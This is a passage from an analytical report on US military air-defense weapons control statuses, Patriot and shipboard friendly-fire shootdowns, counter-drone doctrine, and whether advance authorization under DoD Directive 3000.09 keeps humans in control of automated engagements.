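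The 2007 additions are plausibly linked to the shootdowns, because the Defense Science Board had criticized the poor sharing of air pictures two years earlier. However, the only evidence for this link is its plausibility and the timing.

### Automatic mode after the war

In its 2020 rules of engagement, the U.S. Army mentions automatic mode only when it defines engage hold. The order applies to Patriot and to THAAD, a system that intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes. The Army says the order is mainly meant to prevent a second engagement of a target while the first is still under way.

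That purpose is narrower than protecting an aircraft whose identity is in doubt, which crews could also use the order to do. Engage hold lets missiles already in flight continue, so an operator who wants to save a friendly aircraft after a launch needs hold fire instead.

The 2020 rules do not specify when a battery should be in automatic mode, and they set no new general rule to replace the 1987 preference or the 1997 instruction. The Army may have put the details in restricted manuals. One candidate is the U.S. Army's *IADS Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for an Integrated Air Defense System* (2004), which only the Defense Department and its contractors may receive. Officials decided on that restriction in February 2004, before the inquiries into the shootdowns were published.

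Commanders have a regular way to impose something like the 2003 standby order. The U.S. Army's alert states cover equipment as well as staffing, so a commander could use one to hold launchers back during a quiet period. Unless the order also took the battery out of automatic mode, it would repeat the weakness of 2003, because the computer could fire once the launchers were made ready.

### A battery that can still talk to someone

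The U.S. Army's rule for a battery that has lost contact became more exact. In 1983 the Army noted only that circumstances might force a unit into autonomous operations. Under its 2020 manual, a unit must have lost all voice, data link and chat connections to higher headquarters before it operates autonomously.

Under this definition, each new communication channel makes it harder for a unit to count as autonomous, even if the only one still working is poor. A battery that can exchange typed messages but can't see the joint air picture is still under higher control, although it may know almost as little about friendly air traffic as a battery with no contact. The Patriot battery that fired at the Tornado was in much the same position.

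A rule for total silence also covers a case that is likely to be rarer than partial loss. If each of the three channels were down 5 percent of the time and the failures were independent, the battery would lack its data link 5 percent of the time, but it would lack all three channels only 1/8,000 of the time (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). Real failures often share a cause, such as jamming or a damaged antenna, so the gap would be smaller.

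To prepare for a partial loss of communications, U.S. Army units plan a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency method of communicating, and follow set procedures when one fails. The Army says a backup should not depend on the primary method. A battery that plans to relay messages through its neighbor should therefore check that the neighbor doesn't depend on the same primary link.

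A communications plan helps units stay in contact, but it does not by itself require a crew to be more careful when it has no air picture. A commander could add such a rule, for example by ordering a battery without a data link to ask by voice before firing at anything except a confirmed ballistic missile. McCarthy's thesis went further and questioned whether isolated batteries should operate at all where most air traffic is friendly. The Army's 2020 rules on modes of control set no such condition.

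### Software, displays and training

In the later test of upgraded Patriot software that Hawley describes, badly prepared crews still made similar errors. This is the most direct public evidence on whether the Army improved operators' software and training after the war, and it suggests that the Army had not yet fixed both.

Sharing air pictures also remained a problem. In 2003, a Patriot crew had to reach its battalion through a neighboring unit's radio. In a 2020 manual, the U.S. Army admitted that its air defense systems could still be networked only to a limited extent because each had its own interfaces. The Army planned to solve this with the Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System (IBCS), a common control system meant to connect all its air defense radars, launchers and command posts, but IBCS was still under development.

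A network like IBCS might have helped in both shootdowns. It would have given the Tornado battery a wider air picture. In the F/A-18 case, a different kind of radar might have shown nothing where the Patriot units saw a missile, but operators would have had to treat the missing track as evidence that there was no missile. If the network had only passed the false track to more screens, it could have made everyone more confident that the track was real.

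The U.S. Army divides the work of its fire control sections into five functions: fire control, surveillance, identification, weapons control and information control. One person may handle both identification and fire control when combat is light to moderate, which saves staff but removes a second opinion. Patriot crews in the 2003 war faced mostly light combat in very crowded skies, where a separate person checking identities would have been most valuable.

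The Army's theater-level air and missile defense command certifies brigades for deployment, and the brigades certify battalions and batteries. This makes particular headquarters responsible for readiness, but certification shows that a crew can spot a false missile only if the crew has to do so to pass.

The U.S. Army's 2000 handbook already listed more than ten training devices for Patriot, including a simulator for conducting engagements. Many of the others taught soldiers to repair, move or set up equipment. Hawley complained that the drills of that period were routine, and a better simulator running the same easy scenarios would not have fixed that.

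In the decision-making passage of its 2020 manual, the U.S. Army acknowledges "ambiguous air pictures" and very short timelines, and notes that crews have many automated aids. It asks leaders to train people to realistic standards and streamline the flow of information to speed up decisions. Hawley wanted crews to practice cases in which the computer is wrong. Realistic training could include such cases, but the passage mainly describes the difficulty as too much information and too little time, and does not warn that the aids may mislead crews.

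### Later editions and the one from 2025

A manual published after 2003 was not necessarily a response to the shootdowns. The Federation of American Scientists' *Army Intelligence and Security Doctrine*, a list of published manuals, dates *Patriot Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures* to August 2006, but the Army had published a manual on the same subject in 1995 and might have been due to replace it anyway.

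The joint manual on air and missile threats appeared in 2007, 2012, 2017 and 2023, and the Army's FM 3-01 in 2009, 2015, 2020 and 2025. When a manual comes out every five or six years, a new edition will almost certainly follow any accident within that time, whether or not the accident influenced it. Showing that the events of 2003 changed doctrine therefore requires better evidence than timing, such as a stated reason or a change that closely matches one of the inquiry's findings.

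The U.S. Army gave a different reason for the 2020 edition, writing that its forces faced threats they "have not faced in twenty-five years" and had to prepare for large-scale combat in contested skies. It changed the manual's organization from weapon system to level of command and brought back short-range air defense for units on the move. An Army preparing to meet large numbers of enemy aircraft and missiles has less reason to focus on a war in which most aircraft were friendly.

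The publisher's description of the U.S. Army's August 2025 edition repeats the 2020 account of its purpose and readers almost word for word. The clearest difference in a seller's description is that "multidomain operations" replaces "unified land operations", which reflects a change in the Army's general concept of how it fights. Neither description mentions the control statuses.

The wording of the statuses could still have changed, because the Army takes its definitions from the joint manual, which the Joint Chiefs reissued in April 2023, between the two Army editions. A reader would need to check both the 2023 joint manual and the 2025 Army manual for the exact current wording.

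## Control statuses for short-range weapons and drones

Weapons control statuses matter most to crews who have no time to ask for permission. Crews of short-range weapons usually decide for themselves whether to engage an aircraft, while Patriot crews usually wait for an order. These short-range weapons include Avengers, shoulder-fired Stingers, the guns that shoot down rockets and mortar rounds, and a newer system that the Army mounts on Stryker armored vehicles.

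According to the U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022), the Army often splits a battalion's batteries among several brigades, so a weapon can be many miles from its own headquarters. Commanders can therefore delegate engagement authority down to the leader of a single team. They then control the team's shots only through the rules of engagement, the weapons control status and any fire control order that arrives in time.

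Army units pass local warnings by radio using three code words, none of which gives a crew permission to fire. DYNAMITE means that aircraft or missiles are attacking or inbound. As a rule of thumb, it applies once the threat is within 15 kilometers of the division's or brigade's area. LOOKOUT applies within 30 kilometers, while there is still time to react. SNOWMAN means that nothing threatens the unit. A jet flying at 900 kilometers per hour covers 15 kilometers in one minute, and a helicopter at 250 kilometers per hour takes a little over three and a half minutes.

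### One Stinger engagement

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Low Altitude Air Defense (LAAD) Gunner's Handbook* (2011) describes how a two-Marine team uses the Stinger missile, which the Avenger also carries. The team leader identifies aircraft and decides whether to fire, and the gunner normally operates the missile. The following account combines one of the handbook's sample engagements with its firing procedure.

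The section leader, who commands several teams from a distance, has announced weapons tight. When a radio report gives the direction of an approaching aircraft, the team narrows its search to a sector around that direction. The sector is at least 30 degrees wide because the reported direction may be inaccurate.

The leader spots a jet flying fast and low. The gunner shoulders the launcher, centers the jet in the ring of the sight and presses a switch that sends an IFF challenge. The result is "unknown" and neither Marine can recognize the jet yet, so under weapons tight the gunner may not fire, but keeps tracking. As the jet comes closer, the leader recognizes it as a MiG-23, a Soviet-designed fighter, sees its enemy markings and orders the gunner to engage.

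By then the gunner should have activated the missile and heard the steady tone that means its heat-seeking sensor has locked on. The gunner judges the range of an incoming jet from how much of the sight ring it fills, raises the launcher to the correct angle and holds the trigger for three to five seconds. The leader watches the missile's flight and decides whether the team should fire another.

The handbook allows roughly 5 to 15 seconds to identify a fast jet. A jet flying at 900 kilometers per hour that the team first sees 5 kilometers away will be overhead in 20 seconds. If identification takes 15 seconds, the gunner has barely enough time left to aim and fire. A request to headquarters that took 20 seconds would leave no time to do either.

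Under weapons free, the team could have fired after the unknown IFF result, once it had tried and failed to recognize the jet as friendly. It would have kept trying to identify the jet during the firing sequence, and would have called "hold fire" if it recognized the jet as friendly before launch.

The Marine Corps defines weapons free more forcefully than joint doctrine does. Under joint doctrine, an aircraft not positively identified as friendly "may be engaged". In the Marine handbook, teams "engage all aircraft not positively identified as friendly", which a gunner could read as an order. The U.S. Army's 2022 manual adds a reference to the law of armed conflict to the joint definition, which supports the view that crews may not shoot at a known airliner under weapons free.

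A status can also depend on an aircraft's direction. In another of the U.S. Marine Corps examples, the section leader orders weapons hold for jets flying west between 1:00 and 1:30 p.m., and weapons tight for all other aircraft. At 1:15 the team sees a hostile jet flying west, and may only track and report it. If the jet stops flying west, weapons tight applies and the team may fire. The team may also fire if the jet attacks the unit the team is protecting, because the Marine Corps counts this as self-defense.

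The U.S. Air Force says self-defense "may or may not extend to defense of others", depending on a theater's instructions. Stinger teams need to know which rule applies because their main job is to defend other people. If self-defense covers only the team, weapons hold could bar it from firing to protect nearby infantry under attack.

The Marine Corps also warns about damaged friendly aircraft. Its examples of hostile criteria include releasing smoke over friendly troops and entering a restricted area without permission, and a damaged aircraft on its way home might do both.

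### Why small drones are harder to identify

A Stinger team can learn to recognize a MiG-23, but recognizing a small drone's type is much less helpful. The U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a manual for brigades and smaller units, warns that many friendly drones have no IFF and look similar or identical to enemy drones. Small drones are also hard to detect on radar and quiet enough to arrive almost unnoticed.

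Suppose 200 friendly drones fly past a unit and 160 have no IFF. If the unit can't identify those 160 another way, its crews may fire at all of them under weapons free.

Weapons free is easier to justify against drones than against helicopters because a drone has no crew. But if a friendly drone is shot down, the unit that owns it loses its view of the enemy. A Stinger team normally carries only four missiles, and the smoke from a launch reveals the team's position, so it has to choose which drones to shoot at.

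Weapons tight protects more friendly drones than weapons free, but gives enemy drones longer to drop a bomb or direct artillery. The U.S. Army tells units that meet an unidentified drone to assume it has seen them and to prepare for artillery fire. The right of self-defense is hard to apply to such a drone under weapons hold, because a drone that is only watching isn't attacking anyone, even though shells may follow within minutes.

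The Army lets units delegate engagement authority over drones to lower levels, and tells them to weigh the faster response against the risk of shooting down their own drones. Identifying a drone can be harder than responding in time. If a soldier spots a drone 600 meters away, approaching at 15 meters per second, it will take 40 seconds to arrive. That leaves time for a quick radio call, but headquarters may not know whose drone it is either.

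### Beneath the coordinating altitude

Most small drones fly below the coordinating altitude, the height at which responsibility for airspace passes from one control organization to another. The theater's airspace control authority often assigns the airspace below this altitude to the ground force. Pilots who cross it and units that fire through it should coordinate with the organizations that control the airspace above and below. The coordinating altitude is not the same as the coordination level.

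In its advisory *Control Below the Coordinating Altitude*, which quotes a July 2025 memorandum, the U.S. Air Force argues that existing doctrine already covers this low airspace and that the difficulty is managing large numbers of drones. It objects to new terms such as "air littoral", which could suggest that the airspace just above the troops belongs to the land battle. But the advisory also lists unanswered questions, including who has the authority to prevent fratricide when manned aircraft, drones and artillery get in each other's way. The doctrine is therefore incomplete on a point that matters a great deal to air defense crews.

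The Army relies mainly on procedural control at these heights, and the number of drones strains this method. *Small Unmanned Aircraft System Airspace Management and Control* (Braszko and Marvel, 2025), a handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, gives guidelines for separating drones by height. In the foreword, Brigadier General Cain Baker writes that each maneuver brigade will soon use hundreds of drones.

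| Type of drone | Suggested height above ground | Coordination with the brigade's airspace staff |
|---|---|---|
| Very short-range | Treetop level or below | Usually none |
| Short-range reconnaissance | Up to 300 feet (about 90 meters) | Not always required |
| Medium-range reconnaissance | Up to 1,000 feet (about 300 meters) | Required |
| Long-range reconnaissance | 2,000 to 4,000 feet (about 600 to 1,200 meters) | Required, preferably with at least 30 minutes' notice |

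These layers make collisions less likely, but air defense crews have the least information about the lowest drones. Braszko and Marvel describe, for example, a standing drone zone for each battalion, open 24 hours a day. It extends from about 3 kilometers behind the front line to 3 kilometers beyond the battalion's objective, with a ceiling of 300 feet. Most short-range flights inside it need no separate request.

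A crew that sees a drone at 200 feet in such a zone therefore has no list of flights to check. If the rules treat every drone there as friendly, an enemy drone can avoid being shot at by flying at the same height. If they don't, friendly drones remain unknown, and crews may shoot them down under weapons free.

Battalions and smaller units also see only part of the airspace plan, because they typically receive extracts from the daily orders, which are often classified. According to the U.S. Army, some brigades and battalions lack the computer systems that show the current air picture and depend on higher headquarters to share it.

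A drone that loses its radio link is especially likely to confuse a crew. Operators can program some drones to fly home when this happens. Such a drone may approach friendly troops from the enemy's side, off its planned route, while its operator cannot steer it. Braszko and Marvel recommend a return route that avoids friendly units where possible, and an immediate report to the brigade's airspace staff. The report protects the drone only if the air defense crews receive it before the drone arrives.

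### One status for drones, another for helicopters

A brigade's air defense staff can set separate statuses for airplanes, helicopters and drones, according to the U.S. Army. If the brigade expects a drone attack, its staff could order weapons free against drones and weapons tight against everything else. This would let crews fire at drones sooner without loosening the rule for aircraft with people on board.

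This arrangement depends on crews recognizing the kind of aircraft they see. The US military sorts drones into five groups by weight, speed and normal flying altitude. Group 2 drones weigh up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms), and Group 3 covers heavier drones up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms). Crews can't measure a drone's weight in flight, and a small drone nearby may look like a larger one farther away.

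Two Army manuals define "small drone" differently. The 2022 short-range manual includes Groups 1 through 3, while the 2023 counter-drone manual includes only Groups 1 and 2. The 2023 manual lists the Shahed, an Iranian attack drone, in Group 3. An order for weapons free against small drones would therefore cover the Shahed under the 2022 definition but not under the 2023 one.

Helicopters flying through the same airspace cause further problems. Braszko and Marvel want operators of the lowest-flying drones to "go to ground" immediately when they see a helicopter. If every operator does this, any drone still in the air is more likely to be hostile. But a crew that sees several drones suddenly dive toward friendly troops may think an attack has begun and fire in self-defense.

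Even if weapons tight applies to helicopters, bullets that miss a drone may hit a helicopter behind it.

Planners can keep drones and helicopters apart by time or height. The U.S. Army's *3rd Combat Aviation Brigade Innovates Airspace Management for Congested Battlespace* describes a plan in Poland that accounts for periods when helicopters must fly through airspace that small drones normally use. A U.S. Army briefing on exercises at the Joint Multinational Readiness Center in Germany describes drones flying more than 1,000 feet above the ground, over helicopters landing troops.

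A commander could link the control status to such a plan, for example by ordering weapons hold against drones along the helicopters' route until the helicopters have passed. This would reduce the danger from stray shots and protect friendly drones that were slow to land, but it would also let enemy drones cross the route more easily.

### Findings from the National Training Center

In an exercise at the Army's National Training Center in California, a battery of Stryker-mounted air defense systems supporting a brigade put some of these arrangements into practice. Rodriguez, the center's senior air defense trainer, describes the battery in *Maneuver Short Range Air Defense in Brigade Combat Team Operations* (2025).

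The battery divided engagement authority by type of target. The commander of each vehicle could engage hostile helicopters and Group 1 and 2 drones, but had to report every engagement. The brigade kept authority over airplanes and larger drones. A vehicle commander therefore had to judge whether a drone was in Group 2 or Group 3 to know whether to ask for permission.

The battery's plan did not specify the coordinating altitude, which Rodriguez calls a determining factor for engagements in joint airspace. For a target above that altitude, the division's air defenders must seek engagement authority through the division's air-ground control center, so a crew that doesn't know the altitude can't tell when to do so.

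The brigade also received about 24 shoulder-fired missile systems for soldiers outside the air defense branch. The air defense plan left these soldiers out, and it was unclear whether they had trained and qualified on the weapon. Their shots were missing from the brigade's engagement reports. A headquarters with so little contact with its missile operators can't be sure they have heard about a change from weapons free to weapons tight.

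The brigade's airspace staff, whose job includes keeping track of friendly flights, had too few people and too little training. The battery lent the staff soldiers and ended up doing much of its work. Rodriguez also found that soldiers outside the air defense branch generally misused hand-held counter-drone devices because they had little training with them. Some of these devices jam radio signals, so a soldier who points one at a friendly drone by mistake could bring it down.

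Neither Rodriguez nor Braszko and Marvel report how many friendly drones crews shot down or jammed by mistake. The exercise involved one battery, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Brigades could start to measure the problem by comparing the times and places of their engagements with records of their own missing drones.

### New guidance and wider authority since 2025

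The Army has been revising its drone doctrine quickly. Soldier Systems, a military equipment news site, reported a newer edition of the counter-drone manual, marked May 2025. The U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'* (2026) describes a further revision under way in March 2026 and a forthcoming manual on using small drones. The Army now gives soldiers new drones before writing doctrine based on what they learn. This keeps manuals closer to practice, but soldiers may be flying new drones before air defense crews have settled rules for identifying them.

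Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates counter-drone work across the US government, published the 90-page handbook *Small Drones, Big Problems* in July 2026. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles* describes it as more an introduction to the subject than a work of doctrine.

The authority to engage drones has changed more at bases inside the United States. In overseas theaters, commanders often delegate authority over small drones to the individual services, according to the U.S. Air Force. On U.S. soil, base commanders normally act under federal law or standing rules for the use of force rather than a theater commander's rules of engagement.

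On December 8, 2025, the Secretary of War signed a policy that consolidated about ten older memoranda on drones. The Department of War (the new name for the Defense Department) summarizes it in *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*. Commanders may now take defensive action beyond a base's fence line, and the criteria for a threat include unauthorized surveillance. The department avoided "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" to give commanders more flexibility, and gave them 60 days to issue procedures for their own bases.

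A commander with fewer fixed criteria can respond faster to a drone that fits no standard description. But two bases may treat the same drone differently, and a drone outside the fence may belong to a hobbyist, a company or another government agency. A soldier on guard still needs to know who may identify a drone and how much evidence is required. In a war zone, a control status and hostile criteria would establish this. Each base now has to specify it in its own procedures.

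Several agencies share drone defense around Washington, D.C. Before the 2026 World Cup, Joint Base San Antonio quoted the task force's director, Matt Ross, as saying "we're not there yet" but "we're making progress" in connecting the agencies' sensors with decision-makers and giving authority to the people able to bring a drone down.

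## Whether setting a status keeps people in control of the shot

A commander who sets a weapons control status makes a decision about aircraft that may not have taken off yet. It is unclear whether that decision gives people control over each later shot, especially when a computer can fire without another command. US policy requires weapons to allow human judgment over the use of force but does not specify when someone has to exercise that judgment, so both defenders and critics of automated air defenses can cite the policy.

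### The argument from advance permission

The argument that a status keeps people in control has four premises:

1. A commander chooses the status for a known place and time.
2. The software engages only the targets that the status allows.
3. The crew can stop an engagement that looks wrong.
4. A person who permits a class of shots in advance, and leaves someone able to stop each one, has exercised judgment over every shot in that class.

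If all four are true, human judgment governs each engagement even when nobody presses a button.

The first premise has considerable merit. A commander who orders weapons free over a port from 4 to 6 a.m. may have had hours to study the threat, check the flight schedule and close the civilian routes. A crew with one minute and one screen can do none of this, so the earlier decision may be better informed.

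However, the commander may not know how the software will apply the order. In Patriot's 1987 design, the same aircraft could count as hostile under one set of identification points and unknown under another. A commander who orders weapons tight without knowing which set a battery has loaded has not fully decided which aircraft it may fire on.

Software that learns from data would make this harder. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out that militaries have good reasons to retrain such software on new data from the war they are fighting, but that small changes in the data can alter its behavior in ways that are hard to interpret. Testing a version can also take longer than building the next one. They discuss machine-learning weapons in general, not Patriot. But if an air defense system worked this way, a commander's experience with last month's version might be a poor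 guide to what the same status would permit today.

The second premise is true of an aircraft's label, but the label may not match the aircraft. A computer can comply with weapons tight and still fire at a friendly fighter if the fighter's track is labeled hostile. The third premise depends on the crew having both time and a reason for doubt. A crew can set Patriot's override time to zero, and even 10 seconds help little if the operator sees nothing wrong.

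The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. People can decide in advance about things they haven't seen. A customer who tells a bank to pay every bill from the electric company has, in a reasonable sense, decided to pay next month's bill. But if the bank pays a forged bill, the customer has not decided to pay the forger.

Similarly, a commander who allows automatic fire at ballistic missiles has decided to shoot down ballistic missiles, but not a fighter that the software misclassifies as one. Advance permission therefore gives people good control over correct engagements but much weaker control over mistaken ones. Only the crew's power to stop a shot can compensate for that weakness, so the argument depends mostly on its third premise.

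### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The US rules on this subject are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 edition. Under the directive, commanders and operators of weapons with autonomous functions must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not mention Patriot or weapons control statuses, but its definitions fit Patriot's engagement modes fairly well.

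| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | Closest Patriot setting |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects an individual target or a specific group | Semi-automatic mode |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon selects the target, and an operator can intervene | Automatic mode, with the crew watching |
| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon selects the target, and no operator can intervene | None by design |

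Army doctrine calls a battery "autonomous" when it is cut off from its headquarters, but under the directive the battery is still a semi-autonomous weapon if it is in semi-automatic mode.

Under the directive, a battery in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon, however carefully the commander chose the status. The directive requires a "specific target group" to be a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a general class or type of target. A status always covers a class, so when a commander orders weapons free against ballistic missiles and the battery is in automatic mode, the directive treats the computer, not the commander, as selecting the targets.

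An order to engage one particular enemy formation could count as human selection, but it might not stay valid for long. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade sending a drone swarm against a formation of tanks. If the tanks scatter in the 20 minutes before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one. The same problem would arise in air defense if four enemy aircraft split up and mixed with friendly fighters returning home.

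Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks", if they select "materiel" targets, broadly meaning equipment. A Patriot battery defending an air base fits this description, but a battery following an advancing army fits it less clearly, because for installations the exemption covers "static defense". The directive also doesn't specify whether a crewed airplane counts as materiel.

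There is a sensible reason for the exemption, since people on the base could die if the defense against a time-critical or saturation attack is slow. But it also means that the most demanding review doesn't apply where supervision is hardest. A time-critical attack leaves the crew few seconds to intervene, and a saturation attack divides those seconds among many targets.

Exempt weapons must still meet the rest of the directive. The military services must test them realistically and certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgment. The weapons must also complete engagements within a period and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or request operator input. This limit resembles a control status, which also applies to a given area and time. The directive does not explicitly require a weapon to request input when evidence of a target's identity is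 mixed, although one could read its reference to "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" that way.

### A human in the loop

The directive may soon change because President Trump signed a memorandum on June 5, 2026, ordering the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by early September. Wood and Hamilton still described the 2023 review process as current on September 23, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement since.

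While the update was pending, a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". A person "in the loop" usually means someone who must approve a shot, and a person "on the loop" means someone who watches and can stop it. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already pointed out that the 2012 edition neither required a human in the loop nor used the phrase. The 2023 edition doesn't use it either, and expressly provides for weapons that select and engage targets without further operator input.

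The official may have meant only that a person activates each weapon and remains responsible for it. A Patriot crew in automatic mode is in the loop in that weaker sense, but not in the usual sense of approving each shot. The official's assurance is therefore little evidence of who decides on a particular shot.

Congress may repeat the ambiguity. According to NOTUS, the Senate's version of the 2026 defense bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not define those levels. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon's 2023 revision of the directive, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing into law that people are central to decisions about force. Such a law would give the principle more legal weight, but crews and engineers would still need to know what it requires.

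### The case that control is only nominal

Critics argue that permission given hours earlier and a few seconds of supervision give people only nominal control of the shot. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither edition of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who decides. A commander could therefore set a status, put one soldier at a console and claim to have met the standard.

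Hawley makes a similar complaint about an older requirement. He writes that for roughly 20 years before 2017, Patriot and similar systems had to operate under "positive human control" (which is separate from the positive control of aircraft), but that nobody clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials treated the requirement as met even when there was little more than "a warm body" at the control station. He considers an automated system with an inadequately trained crew to be fully automated in practice.

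If that is right, a battery can lose its human supervision without any change in its software or settings. Suppose an experienced crew hands over to a new one. The status is still weapons tight and the override time is still 10 seconds, but the new crew doesn't know which classifications to question.

The directive only partly answers this objection. It defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Certified training is supposed to ensure that crews can do this, but certification shows only that they met the service's standard. Hawley doubts that even good training would make crews vigilant enough, and he calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation".

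Defenders can reply that the vagueness is deliberate. Just Security cites a 2016 US statement at the United Nations that the right level of human judgment depends on circumstances such as what the weapon does, where it operates, how it might fail and how much time there is. One rule for every weapon would be too loose for a fighter over a city or too strict for a gun that has seconds to stop a mortar round.

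This is a good reason to avoid a single number of seconds in a policy that covers every weapon, but the Army could still set one for Patriot. A commander could, for example, require an override time of at least 20 seconds against a supposed anti-radiation missile whenever friendly aircraft are nearby, and accept the added risk to the radar.

Defenders can also point out that people have tightened control after it failed. According to Hawley, the Army accepted after 2003 that Patriot is not always right, added oversight of its engagement decisions and began teaching crews how to check its classifications. He wrote in 2017 that restrictions similar to the wartime ones were still in place, and that the Air Force kept engagement authority over all Patriot shots. That is stricter than Army doctrine, which usually lets a battalion or lower unit decide whether to engage ballistic missiles. But he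 found that training time had not grown substantially, and crews need practice to use their new freedom to question the computer.

A person can be accountable for a shot without having controlled it, so even if someone is always responsible, a status may not keep people in control. After the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for a tactical director who had probably never meant to fire. The June 2026 memorandum places accountability for military AI within the chain of command, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. That accountability gives commanders a reason to choose statuses carefully.

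Critics are right that a control status and a staffed console do not guarantee control over a mistaken shot. But the status still matters, because choosing weapons tight over weapons free can spare every friendly aircraft that the software has correctly left as unknown, even if the crew is not paying attention.

### Making a person approve each shot

The common remedy is to require a person to approve every engagement, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode. Its value depends mainly on whether that person has evidence the computer lacks.

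Suppose the software wrongly proposes a shot at one friendly flight in 10,000. If *r* is that error rate and *a* is the chance that the operator accepts a wrong proposal, the rate of mistaken shots is *ra*. An operator with a flight plan and a second radar might accept only 5 percent of wrong proposals, which would bring the rate down to one in 200,000. An operator who sees only the computer's own label might accept 90 percent, for a rate of about one in 11,000. Over 41,000 flights, roughly the number in the 2003 war, the first operator would make about 0.2 mistaken shots and the second about 3.7. With no operator at all, there would be 4.1. (The error and acceptance rates are invented.)

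Both operators are "in the loop", but only the first makes much difference. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 made a related point about AI that identifies and recommends targets. They warned that human approval may not ensure control, partly because the technology leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

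Requiring approval also means that the system holds fire when nobody decides in time, whereas an automatic system fires unless the crew intervenes. Suppose the crew fails to decide in time on one target in ten and judges the rest correctly. In a raid of 100 missiles with two friendly aircraft mislabeled among them, requiring approval would let ten missiles through unopposed on average, while automatic fire would put 0.2 friendly aircraft at risk. In a quieter period with one missile and five mislabeled aircraft, requiring approval would let 0.1 missiles through and protect 0.5 aircraft. Requiring approval therefore suits skies full of friendly traffic much better than a mass attack.

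Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, defends human decisions despite having made a disastrous one. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and they hit the wrong place, wounding two Rangers. Several sources that agreed with one another had misled him.

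Ramos thinks software that combined sensor data and flagged contradictions might have helped, but he would still leave the decision to a person. He argues that people can use context to infer intent, such as whether a child beside a road is playing or planting a bomb, while a computer only compares data with patterns it has learned. But he accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered settings, including the open ocean and structured airspace.

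Ramos's concession applies better to an interceptor near the edge of space than to a Patriot battery beside an air base. He says the sky is predictable enough that telling objects apart is straightforward, but Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile even though it was flying a published approach at the published height and speed. But his best argument for human judgment is also weaker in air defense, because a crew looking at a radar track has no face or gesture to interpret. The useful context is mostly information such as flight plans, which a computer could also check.

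### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The best-documented recent test of human decisions came around midnight Greenwich time on December 21, 2024 (already December 22 in the Red Sea), when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F. The jet was from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, in the same strike group as the cruiser.

Several F/A-18s were returning to the carrier from an attack on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, when the cruiser fired two SM-2 surface-to-air missiles at them, according to The Washington Times (2025). One missile brought down a jet, and the other narrowly missed a second. Both crew members of the downed jet ejected and survived, one with minor injuries, the Associated Press (2024) reported.

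Business Insider, which reviewed the Navy's investigation before its release, reports that the cruiser's crew mistook the two jets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. The crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. These accounts describe a human error rather than an automatic launch, but they do not show which engagement mode the ship's Aegis system was in.

The Navy blamed the preparation of the people involved as well as their decisions that night. According to findings quoted by Janes, the cruiser and the strike group had too few chances to train together, the group lacked cohesion, and the cruiser's crew lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. The Navy's 152-page report also describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. The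 War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many contributing problems, some of them systemic.

The strike group was under constant threat from ballistic missiles, anti-ship missiles and attack drones. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that Navy officials still called the accident preventable. The jets' return was known within the group, since they were flying back to its own carrier. The people deciding whether to fire evidently either lacked that information in a usable form or gave it too little weight.

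It is not clear which weapons control status the cruiser was under, though the full investigation may include it. The status may not have mattered much, because if the crew believed that cruise missiles were heading for the ships, they would have been allowed to fire in self-defense even under weapons hold, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was. Checking the speed would also have helped less than with a supposed ballistic missile, because cruise missiles and jets can fly at similar speeds.

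The crew had ways to stop a mistaken engagement, including "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for a suspected friendly fire incident. According to Air Force Times, commanders saw the danger too late for that call to prevent the shootdown. A code word, like a veto over automatic fire, depends on someone recognizing the mistake.

### The F-15Es and the F-16 in 2026

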